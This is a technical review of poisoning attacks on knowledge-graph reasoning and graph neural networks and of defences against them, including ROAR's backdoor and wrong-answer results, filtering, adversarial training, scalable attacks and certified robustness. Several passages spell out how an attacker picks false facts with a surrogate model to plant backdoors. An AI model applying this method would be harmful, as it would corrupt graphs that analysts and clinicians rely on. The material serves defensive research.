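*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test of defences for knowledge-graph reasoning. It studies ROAR, a family of attacks on systems that answer questions with several conditions. In the paper's example, a security analyst asks how to stop malware that targets BusyBox (a software package common on small devices) and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system should identify the malware as Mirai and then find the remedy, which is to reset credentials.

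The system starts with the vectors for BusyBox and for denial-of-service attacks. For each, a small neural network predicts where the vectors of matching malware should lie. Another network combines the two predictions, and a third step moves from the malware to its remedy. The system then answers with the entity nearest to the final point.

An attacker can interfere either by planting false facts in the graph's sources, such as threat reports, or by planting misleading evidence, for example by making malware show extra behaviour that the analyst then includes in the query. The second method lets the attacker add evidence but not remove any.

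Xi, Du and colleagues also distinguish two goals. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants every query that contains a chosen pattern to return a chosen answer. In what they call a targeted attack, the attacker wants the chosen queries to return any wrong answer. Both are targeted in the sense used so far, because the attacker picks the queries, so the second is called a wrong-answer attack below.

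To choose false facts, the attacker first trains a surrogate system on part of the graph, which is often public. The attacker then adjusts the vectors of the entities in the chosen pattern, and of their neighbours, to minimise

(average distance from target queries to the chosen answer) + λ · (average distance from other queries to their right answers)

The second term keeps the system working normally for everyone else. The attacker cannot publish these ideal vectors, so the next step is to find triples that would move the real vectors towards them. The program lists possible triples and drops those of an implausible type. It can link an attack method to a piece of malware, for instance, because the graph already has such links. It then adds the triples that best fit the ideal vectors.

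To find misleading evidence, the program starts from the attacker's answer and follows links in the surrogate graph to evidence that points to that answer. It then adds the best one or two pieces to the query.

The tests covered three areas:

- **Cyber-security:** a graph of 996,000 facts about software vulnerabilities, attack methods and fixes.
- **Medicine:** a graph of 5.6 million facts about symptoms, diseases and treatments.
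- **General knowledge:** extracts from Freebase and WordNet.

The surrogate contained 70% of the cyber graph or 50% of the others. For backdoor attacks, the table gives the share of queries with the attacker's answer in the top five, so a higher number means a more successful attack. For wrong-answer attacks, it gives the share with the right answer in the top five, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

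| Attack and type of query | No attack | False facts only | Misleading evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Backdoor, diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Backdoor, treatment | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Backdoor, Freebase | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Wrong answer, vulnerability | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Wrong answer, diagnosis | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
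| Wrong answer, treatment | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Wrong answer, Freebase | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The highest backdoor score, 0.97, overstates the threat because the queries concerned patients with a sore throat, and the attacker's answer, throat lozenges, was already in the top five for 10% of them. The Freebase result is stronger evidence. The attack raised the share of queries about "Doctor of Medicine" with *The Communist Manifesto*, an unrelated answer, in the top five from 0% to 88%.

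The attacks lowered scores on other queries by at most 0.05, so routine accuracy checks would probably miss them. Between 50 and 100 false facts were enough to get close to the attacks' best results, and 100 facts are about 0.01% of the cyber graph. With 200, the backdoor attacks became less effective, perhaps because the false facts interfered with each other.

The attacks depended heavily on knowledge of the graph. They were much weaker when the surrogate contained less than about 30% of the medical or general graphs, or 50% of the cyber graph. Using a different type of model for the surrogate also weakened them. On treatment queries, the combined backdoor attack then raised the score of the attacker's answer by 0.59 instead of 0.87.

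These results assume that the attacker can place chosen triples directly in the graph. A real attacker would have to write a report that an extractor turns into those triples, or build working malware that shows the extra behaviour. Xi, Du and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this step.

### What the two defences achieved

Xi, Du and colleagues tested a filter that removes the worst-fitting facts, those whose tails lie farthest from the points the system predicts for them. The table shows Hits@5 on unattacked queries.

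| Facts removed | Vulnerability queries | Diagnosis queries | Freebase queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Worst-fitting 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Worst-fitting 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Filtering weakened the attacks. Raising the share removed from 10% to 30% lowered the score of the backdoor attack with false facts by 0.23 on vulnerability queries, but it also lowered the score on legitimate vulnerability queries by almost as much, 0.21. The filter was less effective against attackers who also used misleading evidence.

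Most of the damage comes from the size of the cut. Removing 30% of the cyber graph deletes about 300,000 triples to catch at most a few hundred false ones. The filter also measures fit the same way the attacker does when choosing false triples. The attacker has therefore, in effect, already picked the ones most likely to pass, although the vectors they must fit will differ somewhat after training.

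The other defence was adversarial training on queries. For each training query q with right answer a, the program uses ROAR to make a version with misleading evidence q⁺ and teaches the system to give the same answer to both:

min_θ Σ [L(q, a) + max_{|q⁺| ≤ n} L(q and q⁺, a)]

The limit n is the number of misleading pieces of evidence that the training allows for. The training weakened backdoor attacks, especially when n was larger than the number of pieces the attacker used. It helped much less against wrong-answer attacks. Xi, Du and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's easier task, since any wrong answer counts as success. The training cannot stop an attacker who uses only false facts, because the queries are then normal.

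An earlier version of the work, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021), found instead that the same kind of training worked especially well against wrong-answer attacks. The 2021 experiments made training queries with the wrong-answer version of the query attack, while the 2023 experiments used the combined attack. The attack had also improved by 2023. In 2021, the program looked for misleading evidence near the right answer, and on the cyber graph this evidence alone never produced the attacker's answer. In 2023, the search started from the attacker's answer and succeeded more often than false facts did. The defence may therefore work best against attacks that resemble its training examples, which is a common problem with adversarial training.

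The 2021 preprint also reports that training on adversarial queries reduced accuracy. In the cyber tests, it lowered NDCG@5, which measures how close the right answers are to the top of the first five, by more than 0.19. The undefended system had scored 0.76 on vulnerability queries and 0.66 on queries about fixes. In the tests on drug repurposing (finding new uses for existing drugs), Hits@1 fell by more than 0.11, from between 0.73 and 0.77 without the defense.

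Some loss of accuracy like this is to be expected, because the training teaches the system to give the same answer after someone adds evidence to a query. In a query nobody has tampered with, an extra piece of evidence may be what distinguishes one piece of malware from another, and a system that has learned to discount it will sometimes confuse the two.

In the 2021 tests, removing up to 10% of the facts barely affected the attacks. It slightly lowered accuracy on the cyber graph and slightly raised it on the drug graph. Xi, Pang and colleagues attribute this difference to density, since the drug graph had about 14 times as many links per entity and losing some did it less harm.

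Combining the defences, by removing 1% of the facts and training on adversarial queries, lowered the score of the strongest chosen-answer attack on vulnerability queries from 0.99 to 0.73, while accuracy on other queries fell by only 0.02. On drug–disease queries, the attack's score fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and accuracy rose by 0.04. It is unclear why removing 1% of the facts would undo nearly all the accuracy loss from adversarial training, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

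Even the combined defence did little against false facts alone, lowering that attack's score by 0.05 on vulnerability queries and 0.02 on drug–disease queries. The attacks in this test also kept their default settings, whereas an attacker who knew about the defence could drop the misleading evidence and concentrate on false facts, which alone scored 0.86 on treatment queries in the 2023 tests.

Asking more specific questions helped more against false facts and required no retraining. In the 2021 cyber tests, false facts alone gave the attacker's answer an NDCG@5 of 0.56 when queries contained three separate pieces of evidence, 0.40 with five and 0.27 with seven. Each additional piece adds a condition that the false answer must meet. When attackers also supplied some of the evidence, the extra conditions made almost no difference, and the score was still 0.96 with seven pieces.

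## Making attacks and defences affordable on large graphs

Adversarial training repeats an attack at every training step, so its running time depends on how quickly a program can find damaging edits. FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, which allow 14,541² × 237, or about 50 billion, different triples. Testing one edit exactly takes a full training run. If that took one minute, testing each of the 272,115 possible deletions would take 189 days, and testing every possible addition would take about 95,000 years. The study by Memariani and colleagues, which covered six models and seven small graphs, had 5,082 configurations in total.

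The number of candidate triples grows with the square of the number of entities. WikiKG90Mv2, an extract of Wikidata with 91 million entities, has about 8 quadrillion possible triples for each relation.

### The cost of one training step

An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. Call the cost of the two together C. If the inner maximisation takes k gradient steps, the program needs k such passes to build the perturbation and one more to update the model on the result:

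cost per update = (k + 1) · C

With k = 3, training costs four times as much as usual.

Poisoning takes far more compute. If the attacker considers N edits and testing each one requires a training run of T steps, a single exact step of the defender's training takes N · T · C, where C is the compute for one ordinary training step. With 1,000 candidate edits and 10,000 steps per run, adversarial training would take ten million times as much compute as ordinary training.

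Researchers therefore use approximations. Some have been shown to work on graphs with many relations, others only on graphs with one kind of edge.

| Method | What it avoids | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Searching near the target | Most candidate edits | Attacks on multi-relational graphs |
| Estimating influence | A training run per edit | Attacks on multi-relational graphs |
| Sampling blocks of edges | Storing every possible edge | Attacks on graphs with one kind of edge |
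| Free adversarial training | Extra passes per update | On graphs, accuracy only, mostly with one kind of edge |
| Splitting up the vectors | Fitting them all on one GPU | Accuracy only, on multi-relational graphs |
| Partial retraining | Updating every vector | Proposed for knowledge graphs, no test under attack |
| Surrogate models | Repeating the search for each model | Attacks on both kinds of graph |

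### Fewer candidates and no retraining

Bhardwaj and colleagues consider only triples that share an entity with the target. The average FB15k-237 entity appears in about 37 triples, so a typical target has about 75 candidate deletions. Additions are harder to narrow down because about 14 million possible triples contain at least one of the two target entities. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid most of this search by changing only one entity of an influential triple, which takes at most 14,541 comparisons.

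ROAR also works locally, adjusting only the vectors near the chosen query pattern. Xi and colleagues assume that a few added facts barely change the vectors of distant entities, and report that this approach works well on large graphs. Turning the adjusted vectors into triples still requires a large search. For each nearby entity, the program goes through every relation and almost every other entity. On the cyber-security graph, with 178,000 entities and 23 relations, that is about 4 million candidates per entity before the check for implausible types.

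A local search misses edits made elsewhere in the graph. This probably matters little for attacks on single targets, because the indirect edits described earlier had little effect on them. It could matter more when an attacker wants to establish a false relation pattern, because the planted triples can then be anywhere.

Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a triple without retraining, also require heavy computation because they use the inverse of the matrix **H** of second derivatives. If each vector has 200 numbers, a model of FB15k-237 has about 3 million parameters, so **H** has 8.7 trillion entries and would fill 35 terabytes. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid building **H** by using samples of the training data to estimate the product **H**⁻¹**g**(z) once for each target z. Each candidate then needs only its own gradient and one dot product with that result, which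 avoids 75 training runs when there are 75 candidates.

The estimate is only reliable for small changes near the trained parameters. It also scores triples one at a time, so it can miss groups of triples that jointly support an answer, which seem to be common in FB15k-237. Checking groups exactly soon takes a lot of computation again, because 75 candidates form 2,775 pairs and 67,525 sets of three.

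### Searching the edges in blocks

Graph neural networks use edges to make predictions, so an attacker can compute how much a slight change to any edge would raise the loss. The usual attack stores a number for every pair of nodes, including the vast majority that have no edge between them. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compares the memory this takes with the memory needed for the existing edges alone.

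| Graph | Nodes | Every possible edge | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49,340 TB | 32 GB |

The attack itself needs several times more memory than the table suggests, about 20 GB for PubMed.

A knowledge graph needs one such table of node pairs for each relation. The tables for FB15k-237 take up 200 GB, more than for arXiv, which has over eleven times as many nodes. Bhardwaj and colleagues give this as a reason attacks designed for other graphs do not scale to knowledge graph embeddings.

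Geisler and colleagues' attack, PR-BCD, looks at a random block of possible edges at a time:

1. Draw a block of possible edges and give each a flip probability of zero. Flipping an edge deletes it if it exists and adds it if it does not.
2. Compute the gradient for these edges only, and raise the probabilities of the most harmful flips.
3. Lower the probabilities until they add up to no more than the edit budget.
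4. Replace the edges whose probability is zero with new random ones, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the budget is one edit and four candidate edges have values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 after step 2. Subtracting 0.2 from each and setting negative results to zero gives 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. The program keeps the first two candidates and replaces the other two. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing candidates, fine-tunes the probabilities and uses them to draw the final edits.

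The extra memory depends on the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. Extrapolating from PubMed, Geisler and colleagues estimate that older methods would need about a million terabytes for Papers100M, while theirs ran in 11 GB. The 11 GB figure is for attacks on one node at a time, against a network designed for very large graphs. The largest graph used for attacks on overall accuracy was Products. Changing about 2% of its edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges.

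The search has a weakness in that it never checks most possible edges. Products has about 6 trillion of them, so even if the search replaced its entire block of 10 million edges in each of 500 rounds, it would cover less than 0.1%. This hardly matters on small graphs. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD lowered a standard network's accuracy to 64.5%, slightly below the 66.2% left by the attack that stores every edge. Block size mattered more on larger graphs. A model that withstands the attack could therefore still fail against edits the search did not find.

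Geisler and colleagues also compared PR-BCD with SGA, an attack that searches only a subgraph and plans its edits on a simplified network. With a budget of a quarter of the target's edges, PR-BCD succeeded against 92% of targets in arXiv and SGA against 58%. When the attacks targeted the simplified network, the rates were 91% and 83%. SGA's disadvantage may therefore come mostly from planning on a different network, with a small part due to searching only a subgraph.

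They also propose the Soft Median, a defence that scales to Papers100M. Graph neural networks usually combine a node's neighbours by a sum or an average, which a few extreme neighbours can shift greatly. The Soft Median gives less weight to neighbours far from the median, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours. On Papers100M, it cut the success rate of attacks from about 90% to 30%. In the main comparison on Cora-ML, the attacker planned the edits against an undefended network, so those results are weaker evidence of how the defence would perform against adaptive attacks.

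All these graphs have only one kind of edge. For a graph neural network that handles several relations, the block could consist of triples instead of node pairs. TransE and DistMult do not take the graph as input when making predictions, so an influence estimate could replace the missing gradient, but the combination still needs testing.

### Sharing the backward pass

Adversarial training can save computation in another way when the adversary changes vectors instead of edges, because one backward pass can produce the gradients for both the perturbation and the model's parameters. "Free" adversarial training (Shafahi et al., 2019) uses both gradients. It processes each batch k times in a row, updating the perturbation and the model each time, but makes only 1/k as many passes through the dataset, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training.

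Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, point out a flaw. The program computes each perturbation against the current parameters but trains the next version of the model on it. Their graph version, FLAG, keeps the parameters fixed during the k passes and then updates them once with the average gradient:

θ ← θ − (τ/k) · Σₜ ∇L(θ, **δ**ₜ)

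Here τ is the learning rate and **δ**ₜ is the perturbation at pass t. Each update takes k passes instead of k + 1. With k = 3 and the same number of updates, FLAG needs three times the computation of ordinary training instead of four times, so most of the original free method's reduction in computation is lost.

FLAG changes the nodes' input features but not the edges. It is designed to improve accuracy on ordinary data and sets no separate limit on the perturbation. Kong and colleagues tested it on one graph with several relations, ogbn-mag, where accuracy rose from 46.78% to 47.37%. The gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and they did not attack the trained model.

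For simple embedding models, the inner loop may be unnecessary. The worst small shift in TransE just widens the margin, as shown earlier. DistMult has a similar shortcut. Its score is the dot product of **h** with the vector **r** ∘ **t**, which multiplies the relation and tail position by position. A shift of length ε in **h** can therefore lower the score by at most

ε · ‖**r** ∘ **t**‖

In the earlier example, *anthem* was at (2, 1) and Mila Rodino at (3, 1), so **r** ∘ **t** is (6, 1) and its length is about 6.1. A shift of 0.1 could lower the score from 8 to about 7.4. Calculating this requires one extra vector length per triple, which adds negligible computation even on a very large graph.

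### Splitting the vectors across machines

Adversarial training on a graph the size of Wikidata is possible only if ordinary training is. If each entity's vector has 100 four-byte numbers, the vectors for 91 million entities take up 36 GB, more than the 32 GB of memory on some GPUs. Most training methods also store extra values for each parameter.

Lefebvre and Varoquaux (2025), in *Scalable Feature Learning on Huge Knowledge Graphs for Downstream Machine Learning*, review the main solutions. PyTorch-BigGraph divides the entities into parts and sorts the triples into buckets by the parts containing their head and tail. Ten parts give 100 buckets, and a GPU working on one bucket needs at most two parts, or about 7 GB. DGL-KE divides the graph to reduce data transfer between machines. Marius trains on one machine and keeps some vectors on disk. GE2 speeds up the exchange between main memory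 and several GPUs. *A Semantic Partitioning Method for Large-Scale Training of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2025) proposes dividing the graph by meaning.

With these systems, the extra passes of adversarial training could add relatively little time. *Hardware Acceleration for Knowledge Graph Processing* (2024) describes how a GPU in DGL-KE fetches vectors from main memory, updates them and writes them back. Several attack steps on the same batch could reuse the vectors already on the GPU. If the transfer takes three units of time and one pass takes one unit, an ordinary step takes four units. A step with k = 3 takes seven, or 1.75 times as long instead of four times.

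However, splitting the graph can also weaken the attack used in training. GraphVite, another of these systems, samples its false triples from the local part of the graph, so it may miss the false answer whose score most needs lowering. Marius updates entity vectors asynchronously, so some perturbations would be computed from slightly outdated vectors.

Lefebvre and Varoquaux's own system, SEPAL, avoids training most of the vectors. It trains a conventional model, such as DistMult, on a small core of well-connected entities and then fixes the vectors of the core and the relations. Every other entity starts at zero and gets its vector from its neighbours:

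**u** ← normalise(**u** + α · Σ φ(**v**, **r**))

For each triple (v, r, u), φ(**v**, **r**) is the point where the tail would fit best, which in DistMult is **v** ∘ **r**. SEPAL adds up these points, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. It processed WikiKG90Mv2, which has 601 million triples, on a single 32 GB GPU. In link prediction, it sometimes did worse than PyTorch-BigGraph and DGL-KE, but the differences were not statistically significant.

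This design should limit how far the effects of some false triples spread. A false triple between two entities outside the core cannot change the vectors of relations or core entities. But one planted triple can still greatly change the vector of an entity that has few triples. A false triple inside the core could affect many entities, although core entities usually have many true triples to outweigh it. Lefebvre and Varoquaux did not test any of this.

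### Retraining one part and reusing surrogates

Wikidata gains around 15 million entities a year, so retraining the whole model after every change is impractical. Lefebvre and Varoquaux suggest that SEPAL's method could suit continual updates because new entities can get their vectors from existing ones.

The same idea could reduce the computation needed to test edits. To estimate the effect of one false triple, a tester could retrain only the vectors of its two entities and hold the other 14,539 in FB15k-237 fixed. This would miss changes that reach the target through the relation or other entities. Fully retraining the model for a small sample of edits would be a sensible check on the estimates.

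Partial retraining can also leave traces of an edit that someone has already reverted. Suppose a false triple has moved an entity's vector, and each update after the revert closes 20% of the remaining gap to its original position. After five updates, 33% of the shift remains. Recomputing the vector from the corrected triples, instead of continuing from the poisoned vector, would avoid this.

A surrogate saves computation because edits found in one search can be used against several models. Memariani and colleagues chose edits by averaging the rankings of several surrogates and found broadly the same patterns of damage as when they used the scores of the model under attack. The surrogate can also be trained on part of the graph, as in ROAR. But the SGA comparison shows how much less effective an attack can be when the surrogate differs from the model under attack, so withstanding only edits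 chosen with a surrogate is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

### The graphs in published tests

The table compares ROAR's knowledge graphs, the largest in the attacks described so far, with graphs used for other purposes. The edge counts for Products and Papers100M are calculated from the storage sizes that Geisler and colleagues give.

| Graph | Entities or nodes | Triples or edges | Use |
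|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, training set | 14,541 | 272,115 | Most attacks on embedding models |
| ROAR, medicine | 85,000 | 5.6 million | Attacks and defences |
| ROAR, cyber-security | 178,000 | 996,000 | Attacks and defences |
| Products, one kind of edge | 2.4 million | about 124 million | Attacks on overall accuracy |
| Papers100M, one kind of edge | 111 million | about 1.6 billion | Attacks on single nodes |
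| WikiKG90Mv2 | 91 million | 601 million | Ordinary training |
| Wikidata, July 2025 | about 116 million | about 16 billion | Live graph |

Wikidata has about 650 times as many entities as ROAR's cyber-security graph, and it gains 84 times that graph's total every year.

None of these studies reports adversarial training on a knowledge graph of Wikidata's size. The systems that can handle such a graph have been tested for speed and accuracy. Geisler and colleagues left adversarial training to future work because of its overhead. Their attack took up to ten seconds per step on Papers100M. At ten seconds per step, a 500-step attack would take about 83 minutes, and a million such attacks would take about 158 years on one GPU. Small shifts in the vectors would take far less computation, but they address a different threat.

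### Whether results on small graphs carry over

Even without adversarial edits, a model's accuracy changes with the size of the graph. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested four models on FB15k-237 and two much larger versions of Freebase. The version below on the right has roughly 125 million triples, judging by the counts for its main subject areas.

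| Model | MRR, FB15k-237 | MRR, large Freebase graph |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| DistMult | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| ComplEx | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| RotatE | 0.24 | 0.80 |

ComplEx ranked last on the small graph but beat TransE and DistMult on the large one. The settings may explain part of this, since the FB15k-237 scores are lower than those in Moon and Ko's comparison, where TransE reached 0.293 even with random negatives. Still, the FB15k-237 scores would have given almost no basis for choosing a model.

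These are accuracy results, and no comparable study has measured how resistance to attack changes between a small and a large version of the same graph. In the simplified TransE, the effect of a false triple depends on how many triples its entity has, which suggests that size alone offers no protection. The average WikiKG90Mv2 entity appears in about 13 triples, so one false triple would move it 1/14 of the way to the point where the false triple fits, compared with 1/5 for WN18RR and 1/38 for FB15k-237. A larger graph also has more wrong answers that could lie close to the right one.

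The number of triples per entity is not a reliable guide by itself, though. Memariani and colleagues deleted 10% of the triples in several small graphs. Their most damaging selection method lowered the MRR of TransH, a relative of TransE, by 7.1% on FB15k-237 and 14.7% on WN18RR. These drops fit the density argument, but the drop on UMLS was 23.3%, even though this medical graph has more than twice as many triples per entity as FB15k-237.

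Geisler and colleagues found that larger graphs could be more vulnerable. When edits were capped at a quarter of the target node's edge count, their attack succeeded against 38% of targets in Cora-ML and 92% in arXiv. However, arXiv has more than twice as many edges per node, so the same percentage allowed more edits.

A model's average score over a large graph can also hide subject areas where it performs badly. In Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, DistMult had an MRR of 0.99 for triples about units of measurement but 0.28 for those about books. Many of the book triples give an ISBN, which usually appears in only one triple, so the model has no other evidence for it. A robustness test on a large graph should therefore sample each subject area separately and include entities with few triples.

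Training on more data did not enable the models to reject plausible false triples. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues tested the same four models on separating true triples from false ones on the large graph. When the false answer was of the wrong type, such as a book in place of a person, the models were right 80% to 95% of the time. When it was of the right type, they were right only 57% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was deliberately hard because it used false answers that the models had ranked highly, and some of these may have been true facts missing from Freebase. But an attacker with a surrogate model can choose false answers in the same way.

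How a graph stores facts with more than two participants also affects what an edit budget means. A film role, for example, links an actor, a film and a character, and Freebase and Wikidata store such facts through an extra node. FB15k-237 and one of the large Freebase graphs replace that node with a separate triple for every pair of participants. A fact with four participants becomes six triples, so one false statement in the source can use up six edits of a budget counted in triples. Someone testing a system built on Wikidata should count the statements an attacker has to change rather than the resulting triples.

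## Guarantees that can be proved

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against an edit that nobody tried. A certificate is a proof that a single answer cannot change under any perturbation up to a stated size, however much the attacker knows. The certified answer may still be wrong. The proof also covers only certain kinds of perturbation, so a certificate for small shifts in the vectors may not protect against a triple that an attacker adds to the graph.

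### Smoothing the vectors

Randomized smoothing, a technique best known from image recognition, combines a model's answers from many noisy runs. To answer (Bulgaria, anthem, ?), the program adds Gaussian noise to Bulgaria's vector in each run and records which entity the model ranks first. The smoothed model's answer is the entity ranked first most often.

If an attacker shifts the vector slightly, most of the noisy copies could just as well have come from the original vector, so the shift can change only a limited share of the votes. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every position, and the right answer comes first with a probability of at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then no shift shorter than

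R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. R is called the certified radius.

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply this to knowledge graph embeddings in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*. They estimate p from 1,000 noisy copies and use a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the right answer comes first in 900 copies, the lower bound is about 0.867 and the radius is 1.11σ. If it comes first in all 1,000, the radius is 2.46σ, the largest this test can give. If it comes first in fewer than about 550, there is no certificate.

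In a vector of 200 numbers, the noise has a typical length of σ · √200, or about 14σ, which is much longer than these radii. Most random directions do little harm, but an attacker can choose the worst one, so the guarantee covers only much shorter shifts.

Song and colleagues also train models to tolerate noise. They define a triple's energy E as the negative of its score, add noise **n** to the head's vector, and add a denoising loss to the model's usual one:

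L = L_usual + λ · ‖**n** − **n̂**‖², where **n̂** = −∇E(**h** + **n**, **r**, **t**)

The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. The energy's gradient at the noisy point is meant to reveal the noise, so that the model learns to undo it.

This cannot work literally for a model whose score is a plain product. In DistMult, **n̂** is simply **r** ∘ **t**, whatever the noise was. The noise averages to zero, so the average denoising loss is

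(average of ‖**n**‖²) + ‖**r** ∘ **t**‖²

and training can reduce the second term only by shortening **r** ∘ **t**. In the earlier example that vector was (6, 1), which adds 37 to the loss, while (3, 0.5) would add 9.25. Its length also limits how much a shift in the head can change the score, so the effect should resemble that of adversarial training on small shifts. The same reasoning applies to the basic form of TuckER, which combines the three vectors through a shared block of weights.

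The tests on FB15k-237 added noise to the entity vectors. Certified accuracy is the share of test triples with a radius above zero.

| Model | MRR, moderate noise | MRR, strong noise | Average radius ÷ σ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.262 | 0.133 | 0.321 | 0.194 |
| DistMult | 0.282 | 0.189 | 0.396 | 0.208 |
| ConvE | 0.174 | 0.050 | 0.229 | 0.156 |
| TuckER | 0.255 | 0.141 | 0.520 | 0.253 |
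| TuckER with denoising | 0.294 | 0.286 | 0.526 | 0.253 |

Denoising doubled TuckER's MRR under strong noise but left its certified accuracy unchanged, probably because the certificates were computed with weaker noise, where denoising made little difference. Undefended TuckER got certificates for 25.3% of the triples, and each certificate required it to rank the right answer first in at least 55% of the noisy copies of that triple. This implies a Hits@1 of at least 0.139 under the noise used for certification, whereas its Hits@1 under strong noise was only 0.092. Without any noise, denoising improved link prediction by only about 0.4%.

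The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model, not the ordinary one. Song and colleagues argue that the gap between the two becomes negligible at high confidence, but the confidence level concerns only the estimate of p. Suppose the ordinary model gives a wrong answer in one narrow region next to Bulgaria's vector. Random noise rarely lands there, so p stays high, but an attacker can move the vector straight into it. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to answer each query with the smoothed model's vote, which means scoring the query many times.

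One of their examples shows that a stable answer can be false. The question is which time zone Missouri's capital is in, and they count the denoised model's answer, Eastern Time, as correct. Jefferson City is in the Central Time Zone, which the undefended model had ranked first. The answer key presumably came from the graph.

### Why a retrained model needs a different certificate

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) published the conference version at ESWC, a semantic web conference. Its abstract lists noisy triples and adversarial manipulation among the causes of shifts in the vectors. An edited triple does shift vectors, but the shift can be larger than the certified radius. In the simplified TransE, the false anthem moved Bulgaria by 1 when the country had four triples, while a radius of 1.11σ is 0.56 when σ = 0.5.

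The certificate also assumes that every other vector stays fixed. Retraining moves the vectors for the relation, the right answer and all competing answers too, so the new model needs new certificates. Extending the old ones would require a proven bound on how far each vector can move when the graph changes, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

Experiments on images show that the loss can be large. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinary poisoning attack cut a standard model's accuracy on one class of photographs from 93% to under 1%, while a model trained with Gaussian noise stayed at about 88%. But when Mehra and colleagues designed the poison for noise-trained models, barely visible changes to the training images cut the class's average certified radius by more than 30%. The certificates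 issued for the poisoned models were valid, but on average they covered smaller changes to the input.

Smoothing can provide guarantees against poisoning if the noise is added to the graph before training. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, treat training and prediction as one function whose input is the graph. They make many noisy copies of the graph, train a model on each, and let the models vote. A planted edge is then a change to the function's input, which the certificate covers. A thousand copies require a thousand training runs, although the same models can answer every query.

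Their noise flips each possible edge with a fixed probability, adding it if absent and deleting it if present. In a sparse knowledge graph, the added false triples would far outnumber the original ones. Flipping 0.1% of the 50 billion possible triples in FB15k-237 would add about 50 million false triples to the 272,115 in the training set.

### Voting over separate parts of the graph

Another way to prove a guarantee against poisoning is to divide the graph instead of adding noise to it. A hash function turns each triple's text into a fixed but random-looking number, which determines which of T parts the triple goes in. The program trains a separate model on each part. For a query, each model votes for the entity it ranks first.

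An added triple lands in exactly one part, and a deleted triple disappears from exactly one part. The other T − 1 training sets stay the same, and so do their models and votes. Suppose the winner has nₐ votes and the runner-up has n_b. At worst, an edit turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. The number of edits the answer is certain to survive is therefore

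⌊(nₐ − n_b − τ) / 2⌋

where τ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down.

With a vote of 34 to 9, the gap is 25 and no 12 edits can change the answer. At worst, they leave the vote at 22 to 21, and a thirteenth edit could reverse it. Replacing a triple, as the Bulgaria vandal did, counts as one deletion and one addition, so the guarantee covers six replacements.

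The defender does not need a clean copy of the graph, because the argument also applies to undoing edits. If the vote on a possibly poisoned graph is 34 to 9, undoing any 12 edits would not change the answer. But the limit of 12 edits covers every edit the attacker made anywhere in the graph, even those that have nothing to do with Bulgaria, because any edit could alter the model for the part of the graph it falls in.

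The proof also requires repeatable training. Untouched parts must produce exactly the same models as before, so each part needs a fixed random seed. Negative sampling should draw false answers only from the part's own entities. If it draws them from all entities in the graph, an attacker can change every model by adding a single entity.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proves this kind of guarantee for networks that classify nodes or whole graphs. Its method, PGNNCert, covers any mix of changes made to edges, nodes and node features before training. With 50 parts, some answers were certain to survive 25 changed edges, the most that 50 votes allow. Without an attack, the method lowered accuracy from 0.73 to 0.68 on Cora-ML, the citation network mentioned earlier, and from 0.99 to 0.88 on AIDS, a set of molecule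 graphs. Accuracy on a product graph stayed at 0.81.

Actual attacks may do much less damage than the proof allows. With the Cora-ML graph split into 60 parts, PGNNCert guaranteed the right label for 58.8% of test nodes against 25 changes. When Li, Pang and colleagues ran an existing attack with 40 changes, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%.

They also tried putting all of a node's outgoing edges in the same part. A fake account then changes few votes even if it links to thousands of others. For a knowledge graph, the equivalent would be to hash only the head entity. Any number of false triples with Bulgaria as the head would then change at most one vote, but only one model would have any of the true ones.

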